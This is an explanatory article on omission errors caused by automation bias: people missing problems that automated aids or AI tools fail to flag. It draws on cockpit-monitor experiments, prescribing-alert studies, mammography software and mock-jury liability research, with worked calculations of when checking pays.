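# Omission errors from deferring to AI: problems people miss when they accept AI output without checking it

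## What an omission error is

An omission error is a failure to notice or act on a problem because an automated aid did not point it out. The term comes from research on pilots and their cockpit computers, and it now applies equally to people who work with alert systems, image-reading software and AI programs that write text. For example, a doctor admitting a patient to hospital enters a list of drugs into a system that normally displays a warning when a drug is dangerous for that patient. One drug is contraindicated, meaning the patient should not take it because of their condition or other medicines, but no warning appears. The doctor assumes the order is safe and prescribes the drug, although the drug reference, which opens from the same screen, lists the danger. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) simulated this situation with senior medical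 students in the doctor's place.

In that case, the system passed a dangerous order as fine. This is a false negative, a real problem that an AI or a person lets through. The doctor then let it through too, and only the doctor's miss is the omission error. If the doctor had opened the reference and cancelled the order, the false negative would have done no harm.

Sensitivity is the share of real problems that a person or system detects. A system that flags 90 out of 100 dangerous orders has a sensitivity of 90%. The ten it misses are false negatives, and each can lead to an omission error. Researchers can also measure the sensitivity of the doctor working alone, or of the doctor and system together, but neither can be calculated from the system's sensitivity alone.

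### Where the terms come from

Kathleen Mosier, a researcher at NASA's Ames centre, and Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, developed the terms "omission error" and "commission error" in the 1990s. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA on their joint programme, Skitka wrote that people make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. They make a commission error when they follow an automated instruction or alarm without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. Skitka cites work on both errors going back to 1994.

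*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a pilot on autopilot who makes an omission error by not correcting a drift in altitude. The altimeter disagrees with the flight plan, but the pilot does not act because no alert sounds. A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine because an automated checklist recommends it makes a commission error.

Automation bias underlies both errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, a 1998 study of airline pilots, applied the term to errors that arise when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) credits the 1998 study with introducing the phrase, but it had already appeared in the subtitle of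 *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996). Later writers, including Lyell and colleagues, use "automation bias" for the tendency to rely on automated cues in this way and "error" for the result. This usage is more useful because the tendency can be present when nothing goes wrong, as when a doctor never opens the drug reference but the alerts are right.

Alberdi and colleagues connect the two errors to a distinction between compliance and reliance that Meyer, a researcher on warning systems, discussed in 2004. An operator complies with a system by acting on its warning, and relies on it by taking no action when it indicates that all is well. Undue compliance leads to commission errors and undue reliance to omission errors. The cue in the second case is an absence, and an ambiguous one. A screen without alerts looks the same whether the system checked the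 order and found nothing or does not check for that kind of problem at all. (The students in the prescribing experiment received no information about which types of error the system covered.)

Deference means accepting AI output in place of one's own search or judgement. Jovchevski and colleagues reserve "epistemic deference" for people who have seen evidence against the system's output but follow it anyway because they trust the system more than themselves. They call this strong automation bias. People who never look at the evidence show weak automation bias, which they compare to negligence. Both can lead to omission errors. For example, a doctor might never open the drug reference, or might read the contraindication there and dismiss it, assuming the system would have raised an alert if it mattered.

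### Three meanings of "omission"

A program that writes text can fail in more ways than an alert system, which either flags a problem or doesn't. People use "omission" for at least three different events.

The prescribing case is of the original kind, in which a problem exists and the AI does not flag it. Other examples are screening software that leaves a tumour unmarked and an AI code reviewer that returns no comments on a change with a security hole. A person relying on the tool makes an omission error if they miss the problem because the AI did not flag it.

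A content omission is something that should be in an AI-written text but is missing. For example, an AI program might summarise a patient's notes and leave out a penicillin allergy. The gap is a defect in the summary, and it becomes an omission error when the reviewer signs the summary without noticing. This fits the 1990s definition well, since there is a real hazard, the aid does not present it, and the person does not act on it. What should be included is a matter of judgement. Every summary leaves things out, so one has to know its purpose before calling an absence a fault.

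An error that the AI writes into a text and the reviewer overlooks is hard to classify. Suppose a lawyer asks an AI program to draft a brief, the draft cites a court decision that does not exist, and the lawyer files it. This looks like a commission error, because the program supplied a false statement and the lawyer acted on it without looking the case up, much as a pilot might act on a false warning. But it also sounds like an omission error, because the lawyer's job was to review the draft, and the lawyer missed a defect that nothing in the output marked. Both descriptions are true, and Mosier and Skitka's definitions don't settle which one applies, because they assume an aid that issues alerts and directives about something separate, such as an engine or a flight path, whereas here the reviewer has to inspect the aid's own output.

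*Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease medicine, attributes people's failure to notice invented content to deference, which at least places it under automation bias. Whether a lawyer who misses an invented case has made an error of omission or commission depends on what the lawyer relied on. If the lawyer believed in the case because the program cited it, the mistake is better called a commission error. If the lawyer ran the draft through a separate citation checker and it passed the invented case, the mistake is a plain omission error, because a tool meant to flag problems flagged none. Overlooked errors in AI drafts are therefore a borderline category, and figures for them should be reported alongside the figures for missing alerts but not added to them. They also differ in how a reviewer could find them, because a lawyer can look up an invented case by name,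 but a draft that leaves out a binding precedent against the client gives the lawyer nothing to look up.

In moral psychology, omission bias is the tendency to judge harm through inaction less harshly than equal harm through action. A parent who refuses a vaccine for fear of its side effects, even though the disease is more dangerous, may be showing this bias. It differs from an omission error because the parent knows about both risks and prefers one, while the doctor in the prescribing case does not know there is a decision to make.

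### The unaided baseline

The word "because" in the definition means that the person would have noticed the problem without the AI. This condition is needed since people also miss things on their own. Alberdi and colleagues describe an experienced radar operator who misses a target that the computer did not highlight. The miss is attributed to the computer because the operator would have seen the target if the computer had not been there.

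So a miss is due to deference only if an independent check, made from the source material by someone who has not seen the AI's answer, would probably have caught the problem. The condition can't require certainty, because people sometimes miss errors even when they check the source. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) analysed drug-reference logs from the same prescribing experiment and found that 35% of participants working without alerts, and 46% of those with faulty alerts, missed the error despite having opened the entry that would have exposed it.

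Jovchevski and colleagues include a related condition in their definition of automation bias itself. The person must have had access to contrary evidence, meaning information that someone with the right expertise could have recognised as contradictory with proper effort. On their account, a pilot who missed a fault that no instrument showed did not show automation bias, and neither did an operator whose workload left no reasonable chance to verify anything.

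A person can meet a problem for the first time only once, either with the AI or without it, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened in the other case. The unaided baseline is how often comparable people miss the same problems when they work without the AI. Attributable omissions are the misses with the AI minus the misses expected at that baseline.

Take ten problems that an AI fails to flag. Reviewers working alone miss three of them. Comparable reviewers who have the AI's output miss six. The attributable omissions are 6 − 3 = 3, so deference accounts for three misses, and a report that AI-assisted reviewers "missed six out of ten" would be accurate while suggesting twice the damage. The prescribing experiment has the same shape: students missed 49.1% of the errors with no alert system and 77.8% when the system failed to warn of them, which leaves 28.7 percentage points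 to attribute. Most of the misses would probably have happened anyway. (Lyell and colleagues call every undetected prescribing error an omission error, including those that the same students made in scenarios without an alert system. In the stricter sense only the excess qualifies.)

The baseline has to come from the same problems because the ones an AI fails to flag may well be harder than average. If reviewers miss six of ten such problems with the AI and also miss six working alone, deferring to the AI has caused no extra misses, however careless the aided reviewers may look. For this reason, Skitka compared students with and without a monitoring aid on identical events. This could separate the aid's effect from ordinary inattention.

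The subtraction gives a net figure. Three extra misses might mean that aided reviewers missed three problems they would have caught alone, or that they missed five such problems and caught two that people working alone tend to overlook. The subtraction also measures the whole effect of having the AI, which can include more than deference. Alberdi and colleagues argue that a tool's false prompts can use up time and attention, so that people miss more even when they distrust the tool. In the prescribing experiment, the faulty system also raised one false alarm in every scenario where it failed to warn, and some of the extra misses may have come from that. Attributing the three extra misses in the example to deference assumes that the AI did not cause misses in other ways.

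Whether AI help reduces missed problems overall is a separate question. Suppose the ten unflagged problems are out of a hundred, and the AI correctly flags the other ninety.

| | Missed without AI | Missed with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10 problems the AI does not flag | 3 | 6 |
| 90 problems the AI flags | 27 | 4 |
| All 100 | 30 | 10 |

The AI has cut the misses from thirty to ten, but three of those ten are problems that people would have found if they hadn't deferred to it. Alberdi and colleagues likewise describe operators who miss fewer targets in total but miss some they would have caught alone. They add that these misses matter even when the total falls, because an aid can lower the risk for the average patient while raising it for patients of a certain age or ethnic group.

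### What each kind of evidence can measure

Measuring attributable omissions requires an answer key (a list of the real problems) and a comparison group without the AI. Experiments can have both, because the researchers plant the problems themselves. They can show that an aid causes misses, and how many it causes under test conditions. But the researchers also decide how often the AI fails and how much is at stake, so the rates do not apply to ordinary work. Lyell and colleagues say explicitly that their experiment cannot be used to infer the rate in real clinics, where users, tasks and software accuracy all vary. Studies in which doctors re-read stored scans are closer to practice, and their answer key can come from the patients' later test results.

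Records from real use usually lack an answer key, a list of the problems that were there to find. A hospital's logs might show that doctors opened the drug reference for one order in twenty, which is some evidence about deference, but the logs don't show how many of the other orders were dangerous. Problems that everyone missed aren't recorded. Auditors can build a key for part of the work by re-examining a sample against the source material. They can then count the misses, but they can't tell how many to attribute to the AI without comparing similar work done unaided. Surveys record only what people believe about their own checking. An incident report can establish in detail that one person trusted one output and missed one problem, but not how many others did the same without anyone finding out.

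## Why people stop looking when the AI reports nothing

A person who misses a problem that the AI did not flag may never have looked for it. Or they may have looked straight at it without taking it in, seen it and decided it was harmless, or assumed that finding it was no longer their job. These causes call for different remedies. For example, telling doctors to open the drug reference won't help a doctor who opened it and didn't register the warning.

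Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, proposed a model of these errors based on attention. In their model, people with several things to do shift their attention away from whatever seems to be working without them. How far they shift it depends on the system's record of reliability, their attitude to technology and their workload. As long as the automation works, withdrawing attention has no bad consequences, so people withdraw more of it. A failure interrupts this feedback loop only if people notice it, because otherwise they assume the automation worked. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar pattern in medicine, where clinicians are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are juggling tasks and at the end of a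 shift.

### The mechanisms

The simplest explanation is that people search less. For example, a doctor sees no alert and does not open the drug reference. Parasuraman and Manzey's model predicts that people search even less when they have more other work and when the AI has gone longer without a bad result. Computer logs would show this directly, as fewer pages opened and less time spent on each. People should also search more when it takes less time and effort to establish whether an AI output is right and complete. If the drug reference appeared beside the order, more doctors would read it. Because people who don't search never see the evidence, they should miss obvious problems as well as subtle ones.

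A person can also open the right page and fail to take in what is on it. In the attention model, attention can leave a display while the eyes stay there. This may have happened to the participants in the prescribing experiment who opened the right drug-reference entry and still missed the error. But such misses were only 11 percentage points more common with faulty alerts than with no alerts, and the alert system could have caused only that difference. If people do look without taking things in, logs of opened pages overstate how much they check, and forcing them to open the source will not help much. Eye-tracking should also show people looking at problems that they then fail to report, a prediction researchers have tested with radiologists.

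Sometimes the person notices the sign but dismisses it. *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues on software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays), discusses specialists who find an abnormality they cannot classify, check whether the software marked it, and decide not to recall the patient for further tests because it did not. Researchers had observed specialists using a missing mark this way. The designers intended the marks only to draw attention to an area, and the device's label warned that users "should not be dissuaded from working up a finding" that it left unmarked.

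Attention explains this mechanism less well than it explains the first two. If this mechanism is at work, misses should cluster on ambiguous signs while people still catch the plain ones, and people should be able to describe the sign afterwards and say why they let it go. Having them record a judgement before they see the AI's output should stop them from reversing it. Alberdi and colleagues add a variant that recording a judgement first would not prevent. A specialist who knows that the software's marks are coming may settle on "no recall" more readily, because there will be more information later. If no mark appears, the patient is not recalled, even though the specialist never changed a decision or broke a rule. Instructions may not be able to prevent this.

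The remaining explanation is that people hand responsibility to the AI. Challen and colleagues write that clinicians who accept a system's guidance stop searching for confirming evidence and perhaps transfer responsibility for the decision to the machine, reportedly most of all when it advises that a case is normal. They report this secondhand and give no figure. Parasuraman and Manzey liken this to social loafing, in which people put less effort into a task they share with a group. If that is right, people should check less when they believe someone else will also look, and more when they expect to answer for the result. Making the source easier to open should have little effect on how much they check.

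### What the absence of a flag is worth

Paying less attention to unflagged cases isn't obviously a mistake, because the absence of a flag is evidence. Suppose 1% of cases have a problem, and the AI has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. (Specificity is the share of problem-free cases that the AI correctly leaves unflagged.) Out of 10,000 cases, the AI sorts them like this:

| | Problem | No problem | Total |
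|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |

Ten of the 8,920 unflagged cases have a problem, or one in 892. The rate across all cases is one in 100, so an unflagged case is about nine times less likely to have a problem than the average case. Only one in twelve flagged cases has a problem. False alarms are therefore common, and people who use such a system almost never come across a problem that the AI missed.

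If the AI raises even more false alarms, the absence of a flag becomes more informative than a flag. With a specificity of 50%, a flag raises the chance of a problem only from 1% to 1.8%, while the absence of one lowers it to 0.2%. The mammography software was closer to this, since one study counted about two marks per case on average. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that specialists who saw so many false marks may have learned to treat an unmarked image as a strong sign that the patient was healthy.

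The figure of one in 892 depends on both the AI and how common problems are. If 20% of cases had a problem, about one in 37 unflagged cases would have one, with the same software. An experiment that plants many problems therefore gives its participants much more reason to check than they would have in ordinary work. Rare problems are also harder for people to spot unaided.

### When a check pays

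Whether to check an unflagged case depends on more than the chance of a problem. A check is worth making if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the case has a problem, d is the chance that the check finds it if it is there, L is the loss that finding it would prevent, and c is the cost of checking. Take p as one in 892, d as 0.7 and a check that lasts two minutes. The check pays only if a missed problem would cost more than 2 × 892 ÷ 0.7 minutes, or about 42 hours of work. Without the AI, p would be one in 100 and the threshold just under five hours. A missed cancer is far above both thresholds and a clumsy sentence in a memo is below both. A billing error that takes a day to sort out falls between them: worth checking for without the AI, and not worth it once the AI has passed the bill.

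Skipping checks can be rational, and Joachim Meyer made the general argument for this in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). He argued that how much people rely on a warning system when it gives no warning should depend on how often there is in fact no hazard, and not on how many false alarms it gives. His example is a cockpit indicator for carburettor ice, which can make an engine fail. If the indicator almost never misses ice, and checking for ice distracts the pilot from flying, the pilot should rely on the indicator. Occasionally there will be ice without a warning, and the pilot will make an omission error. Because the pilot was following the best available policy, the error alone does not prove bias.

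Telling people to ignore the absence of a flag can be bad advice. Alberdi and colleagues call such an instruction potentially "normatively incorrect", because the absence of a flag from a good system is informative and a specialist who ignores it will make worse decisions. They would prefer to train people to give it roughly the right weight, though they doubt that people can control a reaction that may be involuntary.

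The argument is valid, but it rests on three assumptions that often fail: people know how reliable the AI is, its errors are spread evenly across cases, and the person who saves the effort of checking also bears the loss when a problem is missed.

Users rarely know the AI's sensitivity, and experience is a poor way to learn it. Someone who never checks unflagged cases never sees the problems among them. Even a user who checks 200 of them perfectly and finds nothing has learnt little. The chance of that result is about 80% if the AI's sensitivity is 90%, and still 33% if its sensitivity is only 50%, when one unflagged case in 179 has a problem. For kinds of problem that the AI was never built to detect, the absence of a flag is no evidence, and the chance of a problem stays at one in 100.

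A good record also may not carry over to new conditions. Challen and colleagues cite a system for reading eye scans that worked well on images from one machine but not on images from another until its developers adjusted for the difference. They warn that a usually reliable system may confidently report a low risk of cancer for a patient unlike those in its training data, when it would be safer to give no prediction.

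People don't seem to follow the rational rule closely, even with practice. In an earlier experiment by Meyer, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), students looked for visual signals with the help of an indicator that was either on or off. Meyer varied how informative its warnings were. The students partly adjusted, but they kept responding to uninformative warnings until the end of the experiment. Although this result concerns warnings more than their absence, it makes it hard to assume that someone who skips a check has weighed the odds.

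Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed a British trial of the mammography software and found that it tended to mark the cancers specialists would have recalled anyway, and to miss most of those they would also have missed. A missing mark is therefore least reliable on the images where specialists most want reassurance. Suppose a specialist sees a shadow and puts the chance of cancer at 30%. If the software's sensitivity and specificity are both 90% for shadows of this kind, the absence of a mark should lower that chance to 4.5%. If its sensitivity for them is only 50%, the chance should fall only to 19%. A specialist who relies on the advertised average in the second case will send home patients with a nearly one in five chance of cancer.

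### What deference costs the pair

The checking rule applies to one case at a time. To compare policies over many cases, we can treat the person and the AI as a pair. Let s be the AI's sensitivity. Of the problems that the AI catches, people detect a share a when they have its output and u1 when they work alone. Of the problems that it misses, they detect m with the AI and u0 alone. The pair then detects sa + (1 − s)m of all problems, and the person alone detects su1 + (1 − s)u0. Subtracting one from the other shows that the AI reduces missed problems overall if

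s(a − u1) > (1 − s)(u0 − m)

The left side is the gain on problems the AI catches. The right side is the attributable omissions per problem, which are the extra misses among problems it doesn't catch.

Suppose there are 1,000 problems and the AI flags 90% of them (s = 0.9). People working alone find 70% of the problems the AI flags and 70% of those it misses (u0 = u1 = 0.7). With the AI, they act on everything it flags (a = 1) but find only 40% of what it misses (m = 0.4). If they checked independently, they would still find 70% of what it misses (m = 0.7).

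| Problems missed | Alone | AI with deference | AI with independent checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 the AI catches | 270 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 the AI misses | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| All 1,000 | 300 | 60 | 30 |

The AI has cut misses by 80%, and half of the remaining misses are due to deference. On these numbers, the AI would reduce total misses as long as its sensitivity was above 50%. Even if people stopped looking for anything the AI hadn't flagged, a sensitivity above 70% would be enough. A fall in total misses is therefore weak evidence that people are still checking.

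Independent checking takes time, however. If problems occur in 1% of cases, the 1,000 problems are spread among 100,000 cases, of which 89,200 are unflagged. Finding the extra 30 means looking harder at every unflagged case, or nearly 3,000 cases for each additional problem found. At two extra minutes per case, that is about 99 hours per problem. This may well be worth it to find a cancer, but it would not be for most office work, where a way to pick out the riskier unflagged cases would be more useful than an order to check everything.

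The example also assumes that the problems the AI misses are no harder for people to find than the rest. If people and the AI tend to miss the same cases, as they did in the mammography trial, u0 is lower than u1. Suppose people working alone find 75% of what the AI catches and 25% of what it misses. They still miss 300 problems in total, but the pair now misses 75 instead of 30, even with perfectly independent checking. Human review therefore adds less protection than the average detection rates suggest. For this reason, Alberdi and colleagues recommend tuning such software towards the cases that people find hard, even if its average accuracy doesn't improve.

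They also recommend estimating effects separately for different classes of case and person, then weighting each by how common it is. The formula shows why a single average can mislead. A highly skilled specialist already finds nearly everything the AI flags, so a − u1 is close to zero, but may do much worse on what the AI misses. In the trial data, the software likewise tended to help weaker specialists on easy cancers and harm stronger ones on difficult cancers. We also can't assume that a is 1. Specialists often did worse with the software on cancers it had marked correctly, possibly because obviously false marks nearby made them discount the true one.

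### Who bears the loss

The remaining assumption was that whoever saves the effort also bears the loss. In medicine, the doctor saves two minutes by skipping the check, but the patient is left with any cancer it would have found. Suppose a missed problem does harm equivalent to 1,000 hours of work, of which the doctor bears 20 through complaints, guilt and legal risk. The total harm is far above the 42-hour threshold, so the check is worth making, but the doctor's share is below it, so the check isn't worth the doctor's own time. Employers can widen this gap by judging doctors on cases per hour, because every check takes time and 891 out of 892 unflagged cases have nothing in them to find.

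Liability could close the gap by making doctors pay for misses. Its effect depends on how courts judge a doctor who disagreed with an AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), an Axios report, describes research on this with mock juries. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published the underlying study in NEJM AI in June 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public judged two invented lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. The researchers randomly assigned participants to versions with no AI, an AI that had also missed the problem, or an AI that had found it. They also told some participants the AI's error rates.

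In the brain-bleed case, 56% sided with the patient when there was no AI, and 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed. If the five groups were equal in size, each had about 260 people, so a six-point gap could easily be chance. When the AI had flagged the abnormality and the radiologist had overruled it, 72.9% sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case and 78.7% in the lung case.

These results give a radiologist a strong reason to take flags seriously but no new reason to examine unflagged scans. Jurors judged a radiologist who missed a bleed along with the AI no more harshly than one who missed it working alone. A radiologist who has limited time and wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has an incentive to spend more time on flagged scans, ordering follow-up tests when in doubt, and less on the rest. Bernstein worries about the unnecessary tests, which Bettelheim discusses as "defensive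 medicine". The study did not observe radiologists at work, so the effect on unflagged scans is an inference from the verdicts.

Telling jurors about the AI's errors made them even more lenient. Some learnt its false omission rate, which is the share of unflagged scans that do have the problem (one in 892 in the earlier example). Only a third of these jurors sided with the patient when both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed. Bernstein attributes this to people sympathising with radiologists once they know that AI makes mistakes. The jurors may also have thought it sensible to trust a system whose all-clears are usually right, in which case they were excusing deference. But Bettelheim reports that, in further work by Bernstein's group, double-checking the AI's results could lower a doctor's risk of being found at fault, though doctors may not have time to do it.

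Agreeing with an AI also looks safer when it recommends a standard treatment. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked American and German adults and German physicians to judge a doctor whose cancer patient was harmed after chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either a standard or a non-standard dose, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. On a seven-point scale of reasonableness, Americans gave doctors who accepted standard advice 5.45 and those who rejected it 4.74. German physicians, who stood in for the experts that German courts appoint, gave 6.03 and 5.31. When the advice was non-standard, accepting and rejecting it received about equal ratings. An unflagged scan resembles the standard-advice case because the AI's output and ordinary practice both favour doing nothing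 further, but the experiment did not include a doctor who trusted the absence of a flag.

There are still too few real verdicts to test any of this. Deepika Srivastava, chief operating officer of the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, told Medical Economics (2025) that AI had not yet been the deciding issue in any documented American malpractice case, and that doctors could be blamed for not using it or for relying on it too heavily. The company's chief executive, Richard Anderson, had still seen almost no such lawsuits by June 2026, according to KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026). For now, the incentive comes from what doctors expect courts to do.

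*Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association asked for new federal and state laws under which doctors would not be liable for harm that an AI product does to a patient. Such laws would reduce the doctor's share of the loss, and therefore the doctor's private incentive to check. But the association also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Disclosure would give doctors some of what they need to estimate p, especially if companies reported sensitivity separately for the kinds of case where their software does badly.

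## Experiments with cockpit monitors and prescribing alerts

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick, who was at NASA's Ames centre, compared undergraduates who had a monitoring aid with undergraduates who did not. The 80 students took part for course credit.

### A simulated flight with and without an aid

Each student sat alone at a computer and did several tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a symbol for their aircraft lined up with a moving target, which took constant attention. They also watched a map and pressed a red or blue button whenever the aircraft passed a marker of that colour. The screen showed four gauges beside the map. If one gauge moved into its red zone, the student had to press the button for that gauge, and if three did so together, the student had to press a reset button. A gauge that the student ignored went back to normal after ten seconds.

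Half of the students also had an automated monitoring aid, which announced events in a corner of the screen and recommended what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong advice. They also said that the gauges and map were always right, so the students could check the aid with just a glance.

Each student faced 100 events over eight flights of 8 minutes 20 seconds. The aid gave a correct prompt for 88 of them, no prompt for six and a wrong instruction for six. Not responding to one of the six unprompted events was scored as an omission error. Any response, even on the wrong button, counted as noticing the event.

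Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, or 41%. Students with the same gauges but no aid missed 0.18 of the same events, or 3%. The difference of 2.26 events per student indicates that almost all of the aided group's misses came from having the aid rather than from general carelessness.

The aid still improved the students' overall scores:

| Events, by what the aid did | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
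|---|---|---|
| 88 with a correct prompt | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 with no prompt | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

(The "about 6" is the unaided total minus the other rows.) Compared with the unaided students, the aided students handled about eleven more events correctly where the aid was right and about six fewer where it was wrong or gave no prompt. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) wrote in the published paper on the experiment, *Does automation bias decision-making?*, that people without the aid "out-performed" those with it. According to the NASA report's scores, they did so only on the events where the aid failed.

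It is less clear whether the aid reduced the number of events students failed to notice. Unaided students had no prompts for any event, yet they got 18% of the 88 ordinary events wrong and missed only 3% of the other six. The scoring probably explains the difference, because pressing the wrong button counted as an error only on the 88. The aid told students which button to press, so it may have helped partly by reducing wrong presses. Skitka does not report how many of the 88 events each group failed to notice.

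The discussion in the NASA report gives one wrong figure. Skitka puts the aided students' accuracy on the six unprompted events at 65%, but they missed an average of 2.44 events, or 41%, so their accuracy was 59%. The table confirms the 2.44 misses, because the aided group's rows add up to 88.67 only with that number. The 65% is probably the rate of commission errors, since students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a magazine account of the published paper that includes an interview with Skitka, gives 41% for missed events and 65% for wrong instructions followed.

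The students underestimated the aid. On average they guessed that it announced 81% of events, but it announced 94%. They still missed events, which suggests that telling them the aid's true accuracy would not have helped and might have made them check less.

Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and map made more omission errors. This fits the idea that people hand the job over to the aid, but the students answered after the flights and may have been explaining their own performance. In the report's correlations, students who thought the aid had failed more often made fewer errors, although Skitka writes that those who thought it most reliable made the fewest. The correlation is weak evidence that suspicion protects people, because only students who caught an unprompted event could know that the aid had missed it.

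If the aided students shifted attention from the gauges to their other tasks, as Parasuraman and Manzey's model predicts, they benefited little. Their joystick tracking was not significantly better than the unaided group's, and they found the session just as difficult.

### A second person, training and prompts

Skitka's group then tried four ways of preventing the errors. They recruited 144 students for the same simulation, 48 working alone and 96 in two-person crews, and gave all of them the aid. In each crew, the pilot handled the joystick and buttons. The co-pilot helped watch for events while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The researchers told both members that they were responsible for monitoring.

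The training came in three versions. Some students learnt that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and others learnt that they must. A third group also learnt what omission and commission errors are, that people with automated aids tend to make them, and how to avoid them, for example by watching the gauges even without a prompt. Separately, half of the students saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid.

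On average, participants missed 1.85 of six unprompted events. This number did not change significantly with a second person, the training or the "Verify" prompt. Only the training reduced commission errors. Students taught about both types of error followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for those told they must verify and 3.84 for those told they could verify. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern in their paper on the crew experiment in the *International Journal of Aviation Psychology*.

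Two of these measures could hardly have reduced omission errors. The word "Verify" appeared only beside an instruction, so when the aid missed an event and gave no instruction, no reminder appeared either. Students told to verify every instruction could do so perfectly and still miss all six unprompted events.

The training about both errors was a fairer test because it told students to keep watching the gauges. It may have worked better on commission errors because students had a definite moment to recall the advice, when the wrong instruction appeared. To avoid omission errors, students had to keep the advice in mind for the whole flight without a reminder on the screen.

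The result for crews is the most surprising. If each person missed 31% of the unprompted events (1.85 out of six) and two people's misses were unrelated, both would miss the same event about 10% of the time, so a crew would miss about 0.6 of the six events. A comparison of 48 crews with 48 people working alone would very probably have detected an improvement that large. The co-pilots therefore did not act as independent checks, and by the strict definition they couldn't have, because they sat in front of the same aid. They were also busy with arithmetic. A second person who has no other duties and works from the source material without seeing the aid's output might do much better.

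None of the measures came close to solving the problem, but some could have helped a little without having a significant effect. The number of misses varied so much between participants that even if a second person had prevented a quarter of them, the result would probably not have been significant. The same goes for the training, where each version had only 32 crews.

### Professional pilots

Students taking part for course credit may not care enough to check, so the 1998 study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and Heers is a useful comparison. The pilots flew "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials, and in the simulated flights they could make both omission and commission errors. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect.

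Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were significantly more likely to double-check it against other information, and made fewer errors. But this finding came from an analysis done after the experiment, and it compares pilots who already differed. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more, in which case making other pilots feel accountable would not make them check more. Later experiments tested other ways of imposing accountability.

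Pilots were also likely to "remember" seeing confirming signs that they expected but that were absent. Aviation Today describes a related result from simulated flights between Los Angeles and San Francisco. Virtually all of the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of a fire. Afterwards, the same pilots said on a questionnaire that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Professionals' accounts of their own checking, even sincere ones, are therefore poor evidence of what they did.

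The engine shutdown was a commission error. Aviation Today mentions another experiment, by different researchers, in which 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of crews with paper checklists. That difference shows an effect of automation on professionals, but it concerns how they responded to information. The 1998 study compared pilots with different degrees of accountability, all of whom used automation, so it cannot show how many unprompted problems they would have caught without automation.

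### Prescribing with correct, faulty and no alerts

Lyell and colleagues also included a comparison with unaided work, but their participants were closer to professional practice. The 120 participants were in the last two years of Australian medical degrees and would soon be prescribing as junior doctors. They worked through nine invented cases, each with a short patient history and a list of three or eight medicines to prescribe. One medicine on every list was dangerous for that patient. A clinical pharmacist rated the danger as potentially lethal in one case, serious in five and significant in three.

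Every student had correct alerts in three cases, faulty alerts in three and no alerts in three. The faulty system gave no warning about the dangerous medicine and a false alarm about a safe one. The researchers randomly assigned the cases to these three conditions so that the hardest errors could not systematically fall in one of them. Before the students started, the researchers told them that the alerts were highly accurate but had occasionally been wrong, and that "you should always double check with the inbuilt drug information reference".

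These are the shares of dangerous medicines that students failed to catch:

| Type of case | No alerts | Correct alerts | Faulty alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% |
| Simple, with an interruption | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% |
| Complex | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% |
| All | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |

The 8.3% of cases missed with correct alerts are not strictly omission errors, because the system warned of the danger and the student overrode the warning. Students often did so because the patient took the medicine regularly or needed it for a particular condition.

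Without alerts, students missed 49.1% of the dangerous medicines. Correct alerts lowered that rate by 40.8 percentage points to 8.3%, and faulty ones raised it by 28.7 points to 77.8%. Each student had equal numbers of both, so the average miss rate with alerts was 43%, slightly lower than without them. At these rates, a system would reduce total misses if it caught more than about 41% of the dangerous medicines, as long as students relied on it to the same degree whatever its accuracy.

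With faulty alerts, however, students left out the safe medicine in 64.3% of cases, compared with 7.4% without alerts. Correct alerts reduced the total number of errors of all kinds, including slips in copying doses, by 58.8%, while faulty alerts raised it by 86.6%. A system that was right only half the time would have made prescribing somewhat worse overall, even though it would have reduced the number of dangerous medicines prescribed.

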